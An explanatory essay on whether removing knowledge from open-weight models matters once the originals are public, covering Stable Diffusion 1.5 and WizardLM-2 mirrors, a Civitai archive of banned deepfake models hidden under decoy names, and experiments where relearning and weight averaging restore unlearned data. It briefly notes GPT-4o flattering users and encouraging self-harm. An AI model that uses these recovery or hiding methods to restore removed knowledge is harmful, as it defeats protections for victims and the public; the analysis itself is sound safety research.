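# Whether removing knowledge from an open-weight model matters when the original weights are already public

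## The argument that removal comes too late

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. After publishing one, its developer may find that it contains material it should not, such as personal data, copyrighted text, images of abuse, or knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. The developer can then alter the model, or train a new one without the material, and publish the result. But the original file, with the material still in it, remains on the disks of people who downloaded it and often on public websites. The objection that removal comes too late is that anyone who wants the material will use the original file.

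Given its premises, the objection is close to a proof. But the premises hold for some people and some purposes and fail for others.

### Weights, and what it means to publish them

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The weights are the numbers in the formula, usually billions of them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that argues for releasing open models in tiers, defines them as the "numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour". To set the weights, a computer feeds in a passage, measures how far the prediction was from the actual next word, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. This long first training run produces a base model. Others build their own versions of it, mostly by fine-tuning, which is further training on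 a smaller set of examples.

The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's machines, and users send requests to it. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, where users can download them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

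Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review guided by more than 100 experts, that nobody can carry out a "wholesale rollback of all existing copies" once weights are public. Hosts such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which makes copies harder to find and significantly hinders many casual malicious users. Motivated people can still get the model if someone has rehosted it elsewhere or kept it on a local disk. The developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot guarantee that users will adopt it, whereas the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone at once.

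How far copies spread depends on the model. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) studies models whose makers have removed their trained tendency to refuse requests. Other people repackage each of these models into compressed formats 2.4 times on average, but the number varies widely. The 192 models from one publisher, huihui-ai, account for roughly 1,800 repackaged copies, or more than nine each. The copies sit under separate accounts and on separate registries, so taking down the original leaves the model in circulation. People sought out these models for a particular property, so the average is a poor guide to how widely an obscure base model that few people wanted would spread.

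### What removal means

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the strict definition. The full training data D is divided into a forget set F, whose influence is to be removed, and a retain set R, which contains the rest. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. "The model trained on R" is therefore a distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if applying the procedure to the model trained on D yields the same distribution as training on R from scratch. It is approximate if the two distributions differ by no more than a stated tolerance.

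The obvious way to achieve exact unlearning is to discard the model and retrain without F. Less expensive methods are hard to find. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can look up a training example in the weights and delete it; the developer can only delete it from the data and train again. For today's largest models, retraining is often prohibitively expensive. Most of what researchers call unlearning in language models therefore adjusts the existing weights so that the unwanted output becomes unlikely, scrambles the model's internal signals on the unwanted topic, or trains the model to answer that it does not know. Yoon and colleagues would call this suppression and keep "unlearning" for the strict sense, but common usage covers both. Here, a cleaned version is any later version from which the developer has removed something,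 whether by adjusting the weights or by retraining, and the original weights are those published before the removal.

Further training can bring back knowledge that a model's developers have suppressed, an effect researchers call relearning. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of training steps, and that the most resistant safeguards last only several hundred steps when outside teams test them. Better methods could fix this weakness, so it is a separate problem from removal coming too late. Even if developers retrained the model perfectly without the knowledge, the original weights would still be public.

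### The argument step by step

1. Someone wants a piece of knowledge that a developer has removed from a model.
2. That person can use any model within reach, and picks the one that serves the purpose best.
3. The original weights are within reach and still hold the knowledge.
4. By publishing a cleaned version, the developer adds one file to the person's choices and takes none away.
5. So the person's best choice is at least as good after the cleaned version appears as it was before.

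In symbols, let M be the set of models the person can get, v(m) the usefulness of model m for the purpose, and c the cleaned version. Then

max of v over M ∪ {c} ≥ max of v over M,

because adding an item to a set cannot lower the set's maximum. If c is no more useful for the purpose than the original, the two sides are equal and the person's position has not changed at all. The quality of the removal does not enter into it. Even with v(c) = 0 the left side stays where it was.

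The second step, that people use the best model they can get, also underlies the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and information. Developers usually cite marginal risk to defend a new release, comparing it with other developers' models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of open-weight release, quantifies one part of marginal risk: how long withholding a model delays each kind of actor. Applied to removal after release, this measure gives different results for people who are treated alike in the argument. Removal doesn't delay someone who already has the original on disk, but someone who has to learn that an older version exists, find a copy and get it running may lose an afternoon or give up.

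### Four premises

The conclusion that removal achieves nothing needs more than the inequality. It needs four premises, and different kinds of case test them.

1. People can still get the original at little cost. The withdrawals of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, and WizardLM-2, a language model, test this, because their publishers took the official files down after the public had had access to them.
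2. The person knows of the original and chooses it. Later releases built on filtered data test this, because they show what people can pick once newer models stand beside the old ones.
3. The cleaned version offers nothing that the original lacks. Experiments that use the old and the new weights together test this.
4. The purpose of removal is to deny knowledge to such a person. Copyright judgments and data-protection law test this, because there a developer may have to remove something for quite different reasons.

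Downloading a model is usually free, but getting one can still take effort. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* finds that a model hosted on Hugging Face without compressed copies and mirrors is not, in practice, available at scale to people who build applications. This counts against the idea that released files stay available forever. The original can survive as a large file under an unfamiliar name, which is enough for a determined individual, but a software company looking for a component will probably never come across it.

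People vary even more in what they know and what they choose. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort the possible users of a powerful open model into four groups. Ordinary users run models as they find them, skilled developers modify them with public tools on a single machine, professional teams can retrain them fully, and well-resourced actors have means comparable to the developer's own. Tse and colleagues stress that one group's work can help another. For example, a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, and an ordinary user then needs only to download the result. The original weights still contain the removed knowledge, so nobody has to restore it, but a user does have to look for them. Most people take the default, meaning the version that a download page, software library or hosting service gives to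 anyone who makes no choice. If that is the cleaned version, a person with no interest in the removed material won't notice that it is gone.

Removal would have some point if any premise other than the third failed, because the original would be hard to get, people would not pick it, or the removal would have a different purpose. But if the third fails, the cleaned version offers the seeker something new, and publishing it may leave that person better off than before. The difference between the original and cleaned files points towards whatever the developer removed, and neither file contains that information alone. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, observe that users of open-weight models often save earlier snapshots for purposes such as fine-tuning, so an attacker may well have both files.

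The objection applies fully when the aim is to keep dangerous instructions from someone determined to get them, but less clearly when the aim is privacy. According to Bogen and colleagues, technical experts and policymakers took up unlearning around 2016 as a way to honour the "right to be forgotten" in European data-protection law. That right protects a person who has asked a company to stop using her data. She may be glad if strangers can no longer extract it, but her claim is against the company, and an old copy on someone else's disk does not obviously settle that claim.

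### How much exposure can fall

Removal can substantially reduce unwanted outputs across a population of users while changing nothing for the people the argument is about. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000,000 people use a model that sometimes gives an unwanted output, such as a private individual's address. The developer publishes a cleaned version that gives that output only 5% as often. Sixty percent of users switch to it, and the rest stay with the original.

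The 400,000 who stay are as exposed as before. The 600,000 who move carry 5% of their former exposure, which amounts to 30,000 users of the original. Together that makes the equivalent of 430,000 users, a fall of 57%. With N users, a share a who move and a residual rate r, the general formula is

exposure = N × [(1 − a) + a × r].

Increasing adoption reduces exposure far more than perfecting the removal. If r fell from 5% to zero, exposure would drop from 430,000 to 400,000. If r stayed at 5% but the share who move rose from 60% to 80%, exposure would drop to 240,000. A developer with a month to spare would do better to use it getting the cleaned version into the places where people get models by default.

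Even retraining can be expected to leave some of the knowledge in place. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those pictures include people's own snapshots of the character, for instance from Disney World.

Now suppose that 200 of the million users want the address, look for the old file and find it. Their exposure hasn't changed, but they are a tiny part of the total of 430,000. If the damage comes from the model printing the address to people who never asked for it, every user counts about equally, and a 57% fall in exposure means 57% less damage. But if the damage comes from one stalker among the 200, removal hasn't reduced it.

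## Stable Diffusion 1.5 and WizardLM-2: what happened after two models were withdrawn

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and WizardLM-2 were both taken down from their publishers' pages in 2024, but neither was a case of unlearning. Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted the model without releasing an altered version. The Microsoft researchers behind WizardLM-2 withdrew it because they had skipped a test, not because they had found something in it to remove.

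The two withdrawals are still the closest real evidence on whether people can get a model after its publisher withdraws it, and whether they keep using it. Stable Diffusion also gives some evidence on who switches to a cleaner model. Stability AI, another company involved in the project, trained versions 2.0 and 2.1 on more strictly filtered images, and for almost two years users could choose between the older model and a filtered one on the same website.

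### Version 1.5 and its filtered successors

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of the University of Munich developed it. Stability AI contributed computing power and released the model to the public in August 2022.

Runway put version 1.5 on Hugging Face that October, apparently without Stability AI's agreement. Almost at once, Hugging Face staff member julien-c announced in the discussion *Legal issue(s)* that Stability AI had asked for a takedown and described the upload as a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied there that there had been no breach, and Stability AI dropped the request.

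Two users in that discussion anticipated much of what followed. One quoted the licence, which grants everyone an irrevocable right to copy the model and pass it on. If that reading is right, people with copies could keep sharing them whatever Runway did later. The other expected Stability AI to make future versions harder to use for pornography, and predicted this would "only result in fewer people deciding to upgrade".

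Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. It was trained on pictures from LAION-5B, a huge index of links to online images and their captions, compiled by the nonprofit LAION. LAION also provides a detector that scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe, which mostly means pornographic. The developer picks a threshold and leaves out pictures that score above it. Microsoft Azure's catalogue entry for the version 2 series lists the threshold as 0.1 and describes it as conservative. A threshold that low excludes even pictures the detector scores as unlikely to be unsafe, many of which must be harmless.

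Stability AI soon released version 2.1, with the filter relaxed almost completely. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* records that one variant of 2.1 started from the 2.0 weights, which had been trained under the strict setting, and trained for 220,000 more steps with the threshold at 0.98. At that threshold, the filter drops only pictures that the detector scores as near-certain matches.

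Many users disliked Stable Diffusion 2.0. "They have nerfed the model," one complained, meaning weakened it, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022). Creative Bloq quoted another who objected to filtering the training data at all, because the detector reacted to "every other classical painting". But Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, found the new version's output noticeably better.

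It is hard to tell how much of this dislike had to do with the filter. The most widely reported complaint was that in 2.0, adding the name of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski to a prompt no longer produced the look users wanted. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* reported that the developers had removed famous modern artists' names from the captions. The Decoder reported that Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, denied removing artists. He attributed the change to 2.0's different text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers the image generator can follow. Earlier versions used an encoder from OpenAI, while 2.0 used one from LAION that had learned different links between names and styles.

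By Mostaque's account, people who stayed with 1.5 to get Rutkowski's style were avoiding a side effect of a change unrelated to the removal of nudity. The reaction to 2.0 is therefore poor evidence of how many people wanted nudity, and better evidence that ordinary users will stay with the original if the new version is worse at what they do every day.

### Abuse images in the training data

A more serious problem with the training data came to light a year later. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023), a report for the Stanford Internet Observatory, described many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. Thiel compared pictures in the dataset with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, searched for pictures that closely resembled the matches, and had outside organisations verify the new candidates. 404 Media's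 *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) counts more than 3,000 suspected images in total, of which outsiders confirmed about a third.

It is unclear how much these images contributed to what the models can produce. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, cautions that their presence need not have changed the output drastically, because a model can combine what it learned about children and about sex. It adds that the images probably had some influence, and that repeated copies could reinforce the likeness of particular victims. A model retrained without them might stop reproducing those likenesses but still be able to produce abuse imagery, much as CommonCanvas can still draw Mickey Mouse. Version 2.0's strict filter addressed this more directly, since a model trained on little nudity has less to combine.

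LAION took the dataset offline at once and released a cleaned version at the end of August 2024, with 2,236 links removed, including 1,008 that the Stanford researchers had found. LAION calls that total an upper bound because many of the links were probably already dead.

Cleaning the dataset helps people who train new models, but it doesn't change models already trained on the old version. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised LAION's work but called for withdrawing the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. The Stanford researchers had identified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery.

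Runway had deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face the day before LAION's announcement, after 22 months of public access. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had recently asked the company why the model was still available, but Runway attributed the deletion to a "planned deprecation of research models and code" that it no longer actively maintained.

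### Where the downloads went

An account named stable-diffusion-v1-5, which has a single member, soon put a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same site. The copy was there by 7 September 2024. On 4 November 2025, Hugging Face listed 2.36 million downloads of it in the previous month, and another 476,000 of a companion model that fills in missing parts of a picture. By then Stable Diffusion 1.5 was three years old, and its publisher had withdrawn it 14 months earlier.

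Another account, Comfy-Org, keeps an archive copy. It describes one file on the archive's Hugging Face page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, as the "exact original hash-identical model". A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one bit of the file gives a different code. Anyone who knows the original's hash can therefore confirm that the archived file is the same. Comfy-Org says it keeps the copy for technical reasons, such as testing software with older models, and notes that the model is several generations out of date.

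Only scattered snapshots are available for comparing 1.5 with its successors. The earliest are from July 2024, a month before the deletion, and show the number of likes on Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page and Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1* page. The later ones come from individual copies.

| Page on Hugging Face | Date | Downloads in a month | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5 (Runway) | 23 July 2024 | no figure | 11,100 |
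| Version 2.1 (Stability AI) | 22 July 2024 | no figure | 3,790 |
| Version 2.1 (Stability AI) | 24 September 2025 | no figure | 4,030 |
| Main community copy of 1.5 (Hugging Face) | 4 November 2025 | 2,360,000 | 886 |
| Another copy of 1.5 (Hugging Face) | April 2025 | 9,410 | no figure |
| A copy of the archive copy (Hugging Face) | July 2026 | 3 | no figure |

Before it was deleted, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had about three times as many likes as 2.1, although it was only slightly older. This fits the prediction that few people would upgrade. But *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) points out that likes are a weak measure of use, because a model can be liked by a small group or used by many people who never click "like".

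There are no monthly download figures from before the deletion for 1.5, 2.1 or SDXL, the larger model that Stability AI released in 2023, so these numbers can't show whether use of 1.5 fell, rose or stayed level. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) explains that Hugging Face gives no historical breakdown of downloads, which is why the researchers began keeping their own daily record in September 2024, just after Runway had deleted the page. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) follows downloads over several years and finds that diffusion models, which include Stable Diffusion, make up about a fifth of them, but that share is not broken down by version.

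*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* warns that automated pipelines and repeated downloads inflate the count, so the 2.36 million downloads represent fewer than 2.36 million people. A company whose test server downloads the model every night adds about thirty downloads a month. The main community copy had only 886 likes after its first 14 months, which would make sense if most of the downloading was done by software whose users never visit the page.

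Among the copies with known figures, the main community copy had about 250 times as many monthly downloads as the next, and the copy of the archive had almost none. A determined person can get the model from any surviving copy, but most other people apparently use whichever one has replaced the original. If Hugging Face removed that copy, casual use would probably drop until another took its place. As of August 2026, Hugging Face hosted at least one other mirror of the model, with its original documentation.

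The filtered successor, version 2.1, was still on Stability AI's page in September 2025, but the page has since stopped working. In *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, users ask for the model back, and other members direct them to unofficial copies. One volunteer set up a working online version. Microsoft Azure still listed 2.1 in March 2026. The user who started the discussion liked the model and wanted a "clean, unfiltered version" of it, perhaps without having noticed that Stability AI had filtered its training data from the start.

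### WizardLM-2

Runway's model had been public for almost two years, so it is no surprise that copies survived. WizardLM-2 was public for a few hours.

A team at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2 in mid-April 2024. The largest version was fine-tuned from Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Microsoft took the files down within hours. The team, WizardLM, apologised on Hugging Face for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for abusive output, and promised to complete it quickly and re-release the model. Microsoft requires an internal safety board to approve any model before release, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, which summarises a report in The Information.

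WizardLM-2 was available for only a few hours. In that time several people downloaded it, and they uploaded it again to Hugging Face and GitHub, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) adds that the WizardLM channel on Discord, a chat service, had a link to a list of copies. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media.

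The withdrawal may even have increased demand. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for paying customers, described Reddit users clamouring for a model they now presumed to be toxic. OctoAI kept WizardLM-2 running under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and had another company, Vijil, test it for toxicity with 9,900 prompts. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, better than the Mixtral model it was built on (89.46) and an earlier Mixtral model that Mistral AI had tuned to follow instructions (92.93). On a set of 50 prompts that attackers might use, it passed 96%, while the other two models passed all of them. OctoAI was selling access to the model, so it had an interest in a good result, and this was not the test that Microsoft required. Still, the results don't suggest that the publicly available model was unusually toxic.

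The team does not appear to have released a tested version afterward. In its Hugging Face posts over the next ten months, it announced a research paper in July 2024 but no new release of WizardLM-2. It also did not announce the 70B version, an intermediate-sized model it had promised for "the coming days" when it published the other two. If the 70B model never came out, it is the only part of WizardLM-2 that the withdrawal kept from the public, and only because Microsoft had not yet published it.

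WizardLM-2 is strong evidence that the original weights stay available after a model is withdrawn, at least when a well-known company releases a model that many people are waiting for. It isn't evidence about who would switch to a cleaned version, because users never got one. There are no download figures for the copies, so we also don't know how many people used them.

### Names written into software

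Both models stayed in circulation because individuals chose to copy them. But most of the 2.36 million monthly downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably came from people running a program in which someone else had already specified the model.

A program that uses an open-weight model typically contains the model's Hugging Face address, which consists of an account name and a model name. The first time the program runs, a software library downloads the files from that address and stores them on the computer. Whoever wrote the address into the program chose the model for everyone who runs it later. Installation guides and course materials repeat the same address, and people copy it into new programs.

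When Runway deleted its Stable Diffusion 1.5 page, code that loaded the model from it stopped working on any machine that did not already have the files. In July 2025, almost a year later, the user aki0327 was still trying to download the model from the old address to train a personalised version (*runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*). The user mistook the error for a licensing problem and asked Hugging Face to reset the licence. Another member explained that the page no longer existed and suggested the main community copy, "with the same content". On the page of an add-on made for 1.5, muhammad-mujtaba-ai told other users that the old address no longer worked and that they should use another copy (*"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*).

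These are two anecdotes, but the fix they describe is the obvious one. When a casual user's program breaks, the quickest way to repair it is to change the account name and get the same weights from somewhere else. Moving to version 2.1 would take more work and might fail, because add-ons trained for 1.5 generally do not work with a model that has a different text encoder. Deleting the original therefore sent people to a copy of it rather than to the filtered successor.

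A publisher also can't withdraw versions that other people have derived from its model. Apple's conversion of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for its own devices, *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5*, was still up in September 2025. The OpenVINO project, which adapts models to Intel hardware, uploaded files for its *stable-diffusion-v1-5-fp16-ov* after Runway had withdrawn the original. A conversion for another software library, on Hugging Face in August 2026, lists the main community copy as its source. Developers are thus still adapting the old model for new software.

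*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps such lines of descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One fairly small family begins with an IBM language model and includes 146 derived versions over five generations, many of them built on other derived versions. If IBM found a problem in the original model and withdrew it, those 146 would still be available.

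A warning might not reach people who use later models either. Only about two thirds of the models have a model card, the page that explains what a model is and how to use it, and Laufer and colleagues find that the cards tend to get shorter with each generation. Someone who downloads a fifth-generation model may have no way of knowing that the developer has since removed something from its ancestor.

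### When the host switches a model off

The provider of a closed model can make all its users switch to another model by announcing a date from which requests to the old one will fail. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how programmers respond. He collected 22,555 code changes from 17,703 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and matched them to the dates on which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired particular models.

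After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that programmers made 82% of the changes after the shutdown. The median delay across all the matched changes was 39 days. Popular projects were no quicker than obscure ones. Projects that had already been through one retirement did no better at the next, though there were only 85 of them. In 94% of the cases, the model's name was in the program's source code, where a programmer has to change it, rather than in a separate settings file.

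A long, firm notice period made a large difference to when programmers switched. Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days' notice, and 89% of the moves away from its models came after the shutdown. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a service for building applications, and only 13% of moves came after the shutdown. Notice may not explain the whole gap, because leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting a program, which takes planning in any case. When Google postponed the date for one of its Gemini models, programmers moved at a slow, steady rate and largely ignored both deadlines.

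Kim could count only projects whose programmers changed the model and mentioned it in their notes. This leaves out abandoned projects, so the 82% is a share of the projects counted, not of all projects that used the old models. Of the late changes that human reviewers confirmed as genuine, they classed 40% as repairs to a working product and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a breakdown.

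Even so, the study suggests that a developer can expect little from simply announcing a cleaned version of an open-weight model. If four in five of the programmers who do switch models wait until the old one has stopped working, few will switch from an open-weight model that never stops working on their own machines.

Only 8% of the programmers in Kim's study switched to another company. Most of the others stayed with the same provider, usually moving to the successor it recommended, and they could not restore the old model because only the provider had it. Runway's deletion broke programs in much the same way, but users did not need a successor because the old model was available under another name.

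Runway could have kept the model's address and replaced the files there with a cleaned version, an approach neither case tested. Programs that downloaded the model by name would then have received the cleaned files on every fresh installation. Instead, Runway deleted the page and gave up an address that thousands of programs were using, and a volunteer's copy became the new default.

### The Civitai archive

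Some withdrawals have made models harder to find. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, announced under pressure from payment companies that it would ban models made to recreate real people. Many of its users had used such models to make pornography of women without their consent. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of these models.

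Users began organising on Discord earlier that month, as soon as Civitai hinted at new rules. They stepped up their efforts when Civitai announced the ban and gave uploaders a short period before it deleted their models. One user shared a program that copies models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 of the banned models ended up there. Advance notice helped Civitai's users save the old models, whereas in Kim's study it helped programmers move to a new one in time.

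The archivists hid the saved models on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". Nothing on the models' pages reveals who they depict, so searching for a celebrity's name finds nothing. To find a model, a person has to know about the archivists' separate website and enter the model's former name, old Civitai link or hash there. The site then shows sample pictures and links to the copies.

Casual users who would have typed a name into Civitai's search box and downloaded the first result now have to learn that the archive exists and how to use it, and some will presumably give up. A determined user loses only a few minutes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is easier to find because its main copy is public under almost the same name as the original, and even a beginner could get it by asking on a forum. The Civitai archive is probably less visible because the archivists had good reason to expect another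 deletion. Whoever copied Stable Diffusion 1.5 had little reason to hide it, since the licence allowed redistribution and respectable companies were using the model.

Even determined users probably cannot count on finding every deleted model. An organised campaign with its own software had archived 5,000 of the 50,000 models that Civitai deleted, or a tenth. The share that survives may be higher, because there may be copies on other sites or private disks, and the archivists were still adding models when 404 Media published its article. But a model is copied only if somebody wants it, and a model of a little-known person may have had only a handful of users, so deleting it may have worked.

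## An experiment on averaging the original and the unlearned weights

Weights are numbers, so anyone with both the original and unlearned versions of a model can combine them into new weights. If some mixture is more useful than the original to a person seeking the removed knowledge, then access to the unlearned version helps that person.

### How averaging works

The simplest mixture is an average, taken weight by weight, which researchers call interpolation:

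mixed weights = original + a × (unlearned − original).

The number a runs from 0, which gives the original model, to 1, which gives the unlearned one. If a weight is 0.80 in the original and 0.60 in the unlearned model, it becomes 0.75 at a = 0.25 and 0.70 at a = 0.5. The two models must have the same arrangement of weights, as an unlearned model and its original normally do. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 can't be averaged with each other this way because they have different text encoders.

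Interpolation is a form of model merging. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) defines merging as combining separately trained networks directly through their weights, with no more training data and little or no further optimisation. Another form, task arithmetic, uses the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, called a task vector. *UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) explains that people use simple arithmetic on task vectors to combine or suppress behaviours without retraining. The part of the formula in parentheses is the task vector of the unlearning, and *a* sets how much of it to apply.

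Averaging the weights of two good models can produce a useless one, because two networks can do the same job with their weights set in incompatible ways. Similarly, if two good paths follow opposite shores of a lake, the point halfway between them is in the water.

Researchers detect this with the loss, a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are. If averaging does no harm, the loss of the mixture stays at or below the corresponding average of the two losses:

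loss(mixed) ≤ (1 − a) × loss(original) + a × loss(unlearned).

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, use this condition to define a path without a barrier. If the two models have losses of 0.2 and 0.4, the halfway model should have a loss of at most 0.3, and a loss of 2.0 would be a barrier. Two models have linear mode connectivity, or are linearly connected, when every average between them still works. An unlearned model is meant to do badly on the forget set, so for unlearning, an average works if it performs well on everything else.

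### Unlearned image classifiers

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), averaged original and unlearned weights in small image classifiers. They chose small models so they could retrain each one from scratch without the images it was meant to forget (the forget set) and see how a model behaves after complete removal. Their main model, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and then tried to make it forget 500 of the 5,000 airplane images.

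The experiment used 500 pictures of airplanes that look unlike most others. A model can usually recognise an ordinary airplane it has never seen, so its accuracy on ordinary pictures is weak evidence of whether it was trained on them. The original model had learned these unusual pictures, while a model retrained without them got only about half right.

Siddiqui and colleagues compared nine ways of unlearning, which fall into three broad types:

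- Some change the model's answers. SCRUB trains the model to keep agreeing with the original on retained pictures and to disagree with it on forgotten ones. NegGrad+ raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. Random Relabeling trains the model on random labels for the forgotten pictures.
- Circuit Breakers, originally designed for language models, changes the internal signals that the forgotten pictures produce.
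- The rest act on the weights. Catastrophic Forgetting and L1-Sparse train on the retain set while shrinking the weights. Selective Synaptic Dampening weakens those that matter most for the forget set. Two cruder methods halve every weight or set a fifth of them to zero, then repair the model by training on the retain set.

The researchers then averaged the original and unlearned weights in different proportions and measured each mixture's accuracy on new test pictures, the retain set and the forget set. Many of the unlearned models were linearly connected to the original, including SCRUB's, which showed no barrier. There were barriers for Catastrophic Forgetting, L1-Sparse and the model retrained from scratch, even though the retraining had started from the same random weights as the original model's training.

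### Recovery without the forgotten pictures

A second experiment suggests that the connected models had never lost the forgotten pictures. Siddiqui and colleagues trained the unlearned models for ten more passes on the retain set, which contains none of the 500 pictures. For SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and Random Relabeling, accuracy on the forget set rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. The retrained model had the same extra training and stayed near 50%, so the recovery must come from traces of the 500 pictures that unlearning had left in the weights, rather than from learning more about airplanes in general.

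Researchers have long known that neural networks behave this way. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites work going back to the 1980s in which training a network on unrelated associations restored others that it had forgotten.

A developer could easily miss the problem by relying on a membership-inference attack, a common check that tries to tell whether a given picture was in the training data. A simple version of this attack on the SCRUB model was right 51.6% of the time, barely better than chance, so the unlearning would have seemed successful. TAR, a safeguard designed to resist retraining, did not help when the researchers added it to the unlearned classifiers, although it had worked on language models.

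Recovery matters most when the original model has become hard to find, because attackers can still recover the removed material from a cleaned version that everyone can download. In these experiments, the attacker also had the retain set, which the developer of a language model may not have published. The attack also worked with unseen pictures from the same collection instead of the retain set, but somewhat less well.

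### Distance from the original and what it costs

The methods that failed had barely changed the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance between each unlearned model and its original by squaring the change in every weight, adding the squares and taking the square root. In general, the greater this distance, the less the forgotten pictures came back. Distance was a better predictor of their return than the presence of a barrier.

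They therefore designed methods that move the weights away from the original. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg rewards distance from the original weights during training. A third method, CBFT, creates a barrier by raising the loss at the midpoint between the original and unlearned weights. It produced a larger barrier, as intended, but left the weights fairly close to the original, and it resisted relearning less well than the other two on CIFAR-10.

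The methods that best resisted relearning also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. The results below are for one of the new methods and one of the better older ones, after 1 and 100 passes of unlearning.

| Method and passes of unlearning | Test accuracy after unlearning | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | Test accuracy after retain-set training | Forget-set accuracy after retain-set training |
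|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting, 1 | 93.8% | 100% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting, 100 | 88.2% | 41.8% | 92.8% | 66.1% |
| Weight Distortion, 1 | 84.5% | 43.5% | 90.1% | 61.1% |
| Weight Distortion, 100 | 86.0% | 45.8% | 89.6% | 58.6% |

One pass of Catastrophic Forgetting removed nothing, so its 93.8% test accuracy is a fair estimate of the original model's. Weight Distortion scored 8 or 9 points lower. A developer could regain about half of this loss by training on the retain set before publishing, but this would also cause some recovery on the forget set. Even the best result in the table, 58.6%, is above the retrained model's roughly 50%.

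Weight Distortion is also faster, since it was already effective after one pass. Running 100 passes of unlearning took about two and a half hours and training the original model took about three, so a developer who needed 100 passes might as well retrain.

Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable to relearning on ResNet-34, which has nearly twice as many weights as ResNet-18, when the researchers kept the ResNet-18 settings. They suspect that the settings were wrong for the larger model. Weight Distortion held up fairly well on Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution pictures. Training on the retain set raised its forget-set accuracy from 74.0% to 78.9%, while SCRUB's rose from 85.7% to 93.4%.

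Moving the weights far from the original can also destroy abilities that the developer wants to keep. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) removed 12 styles or objects from a version of Stable Diffusion, starting each removal from the result of the previous one. The weights drifted further and further from the original, and after only a few removals the model was losing concepts it was supposed to keep. When the researchers removed all the concepts together, starting from the original, the weights stayed closer to it and the model kept more of its abilities, but they had to repeat the earlier removals with every new request.

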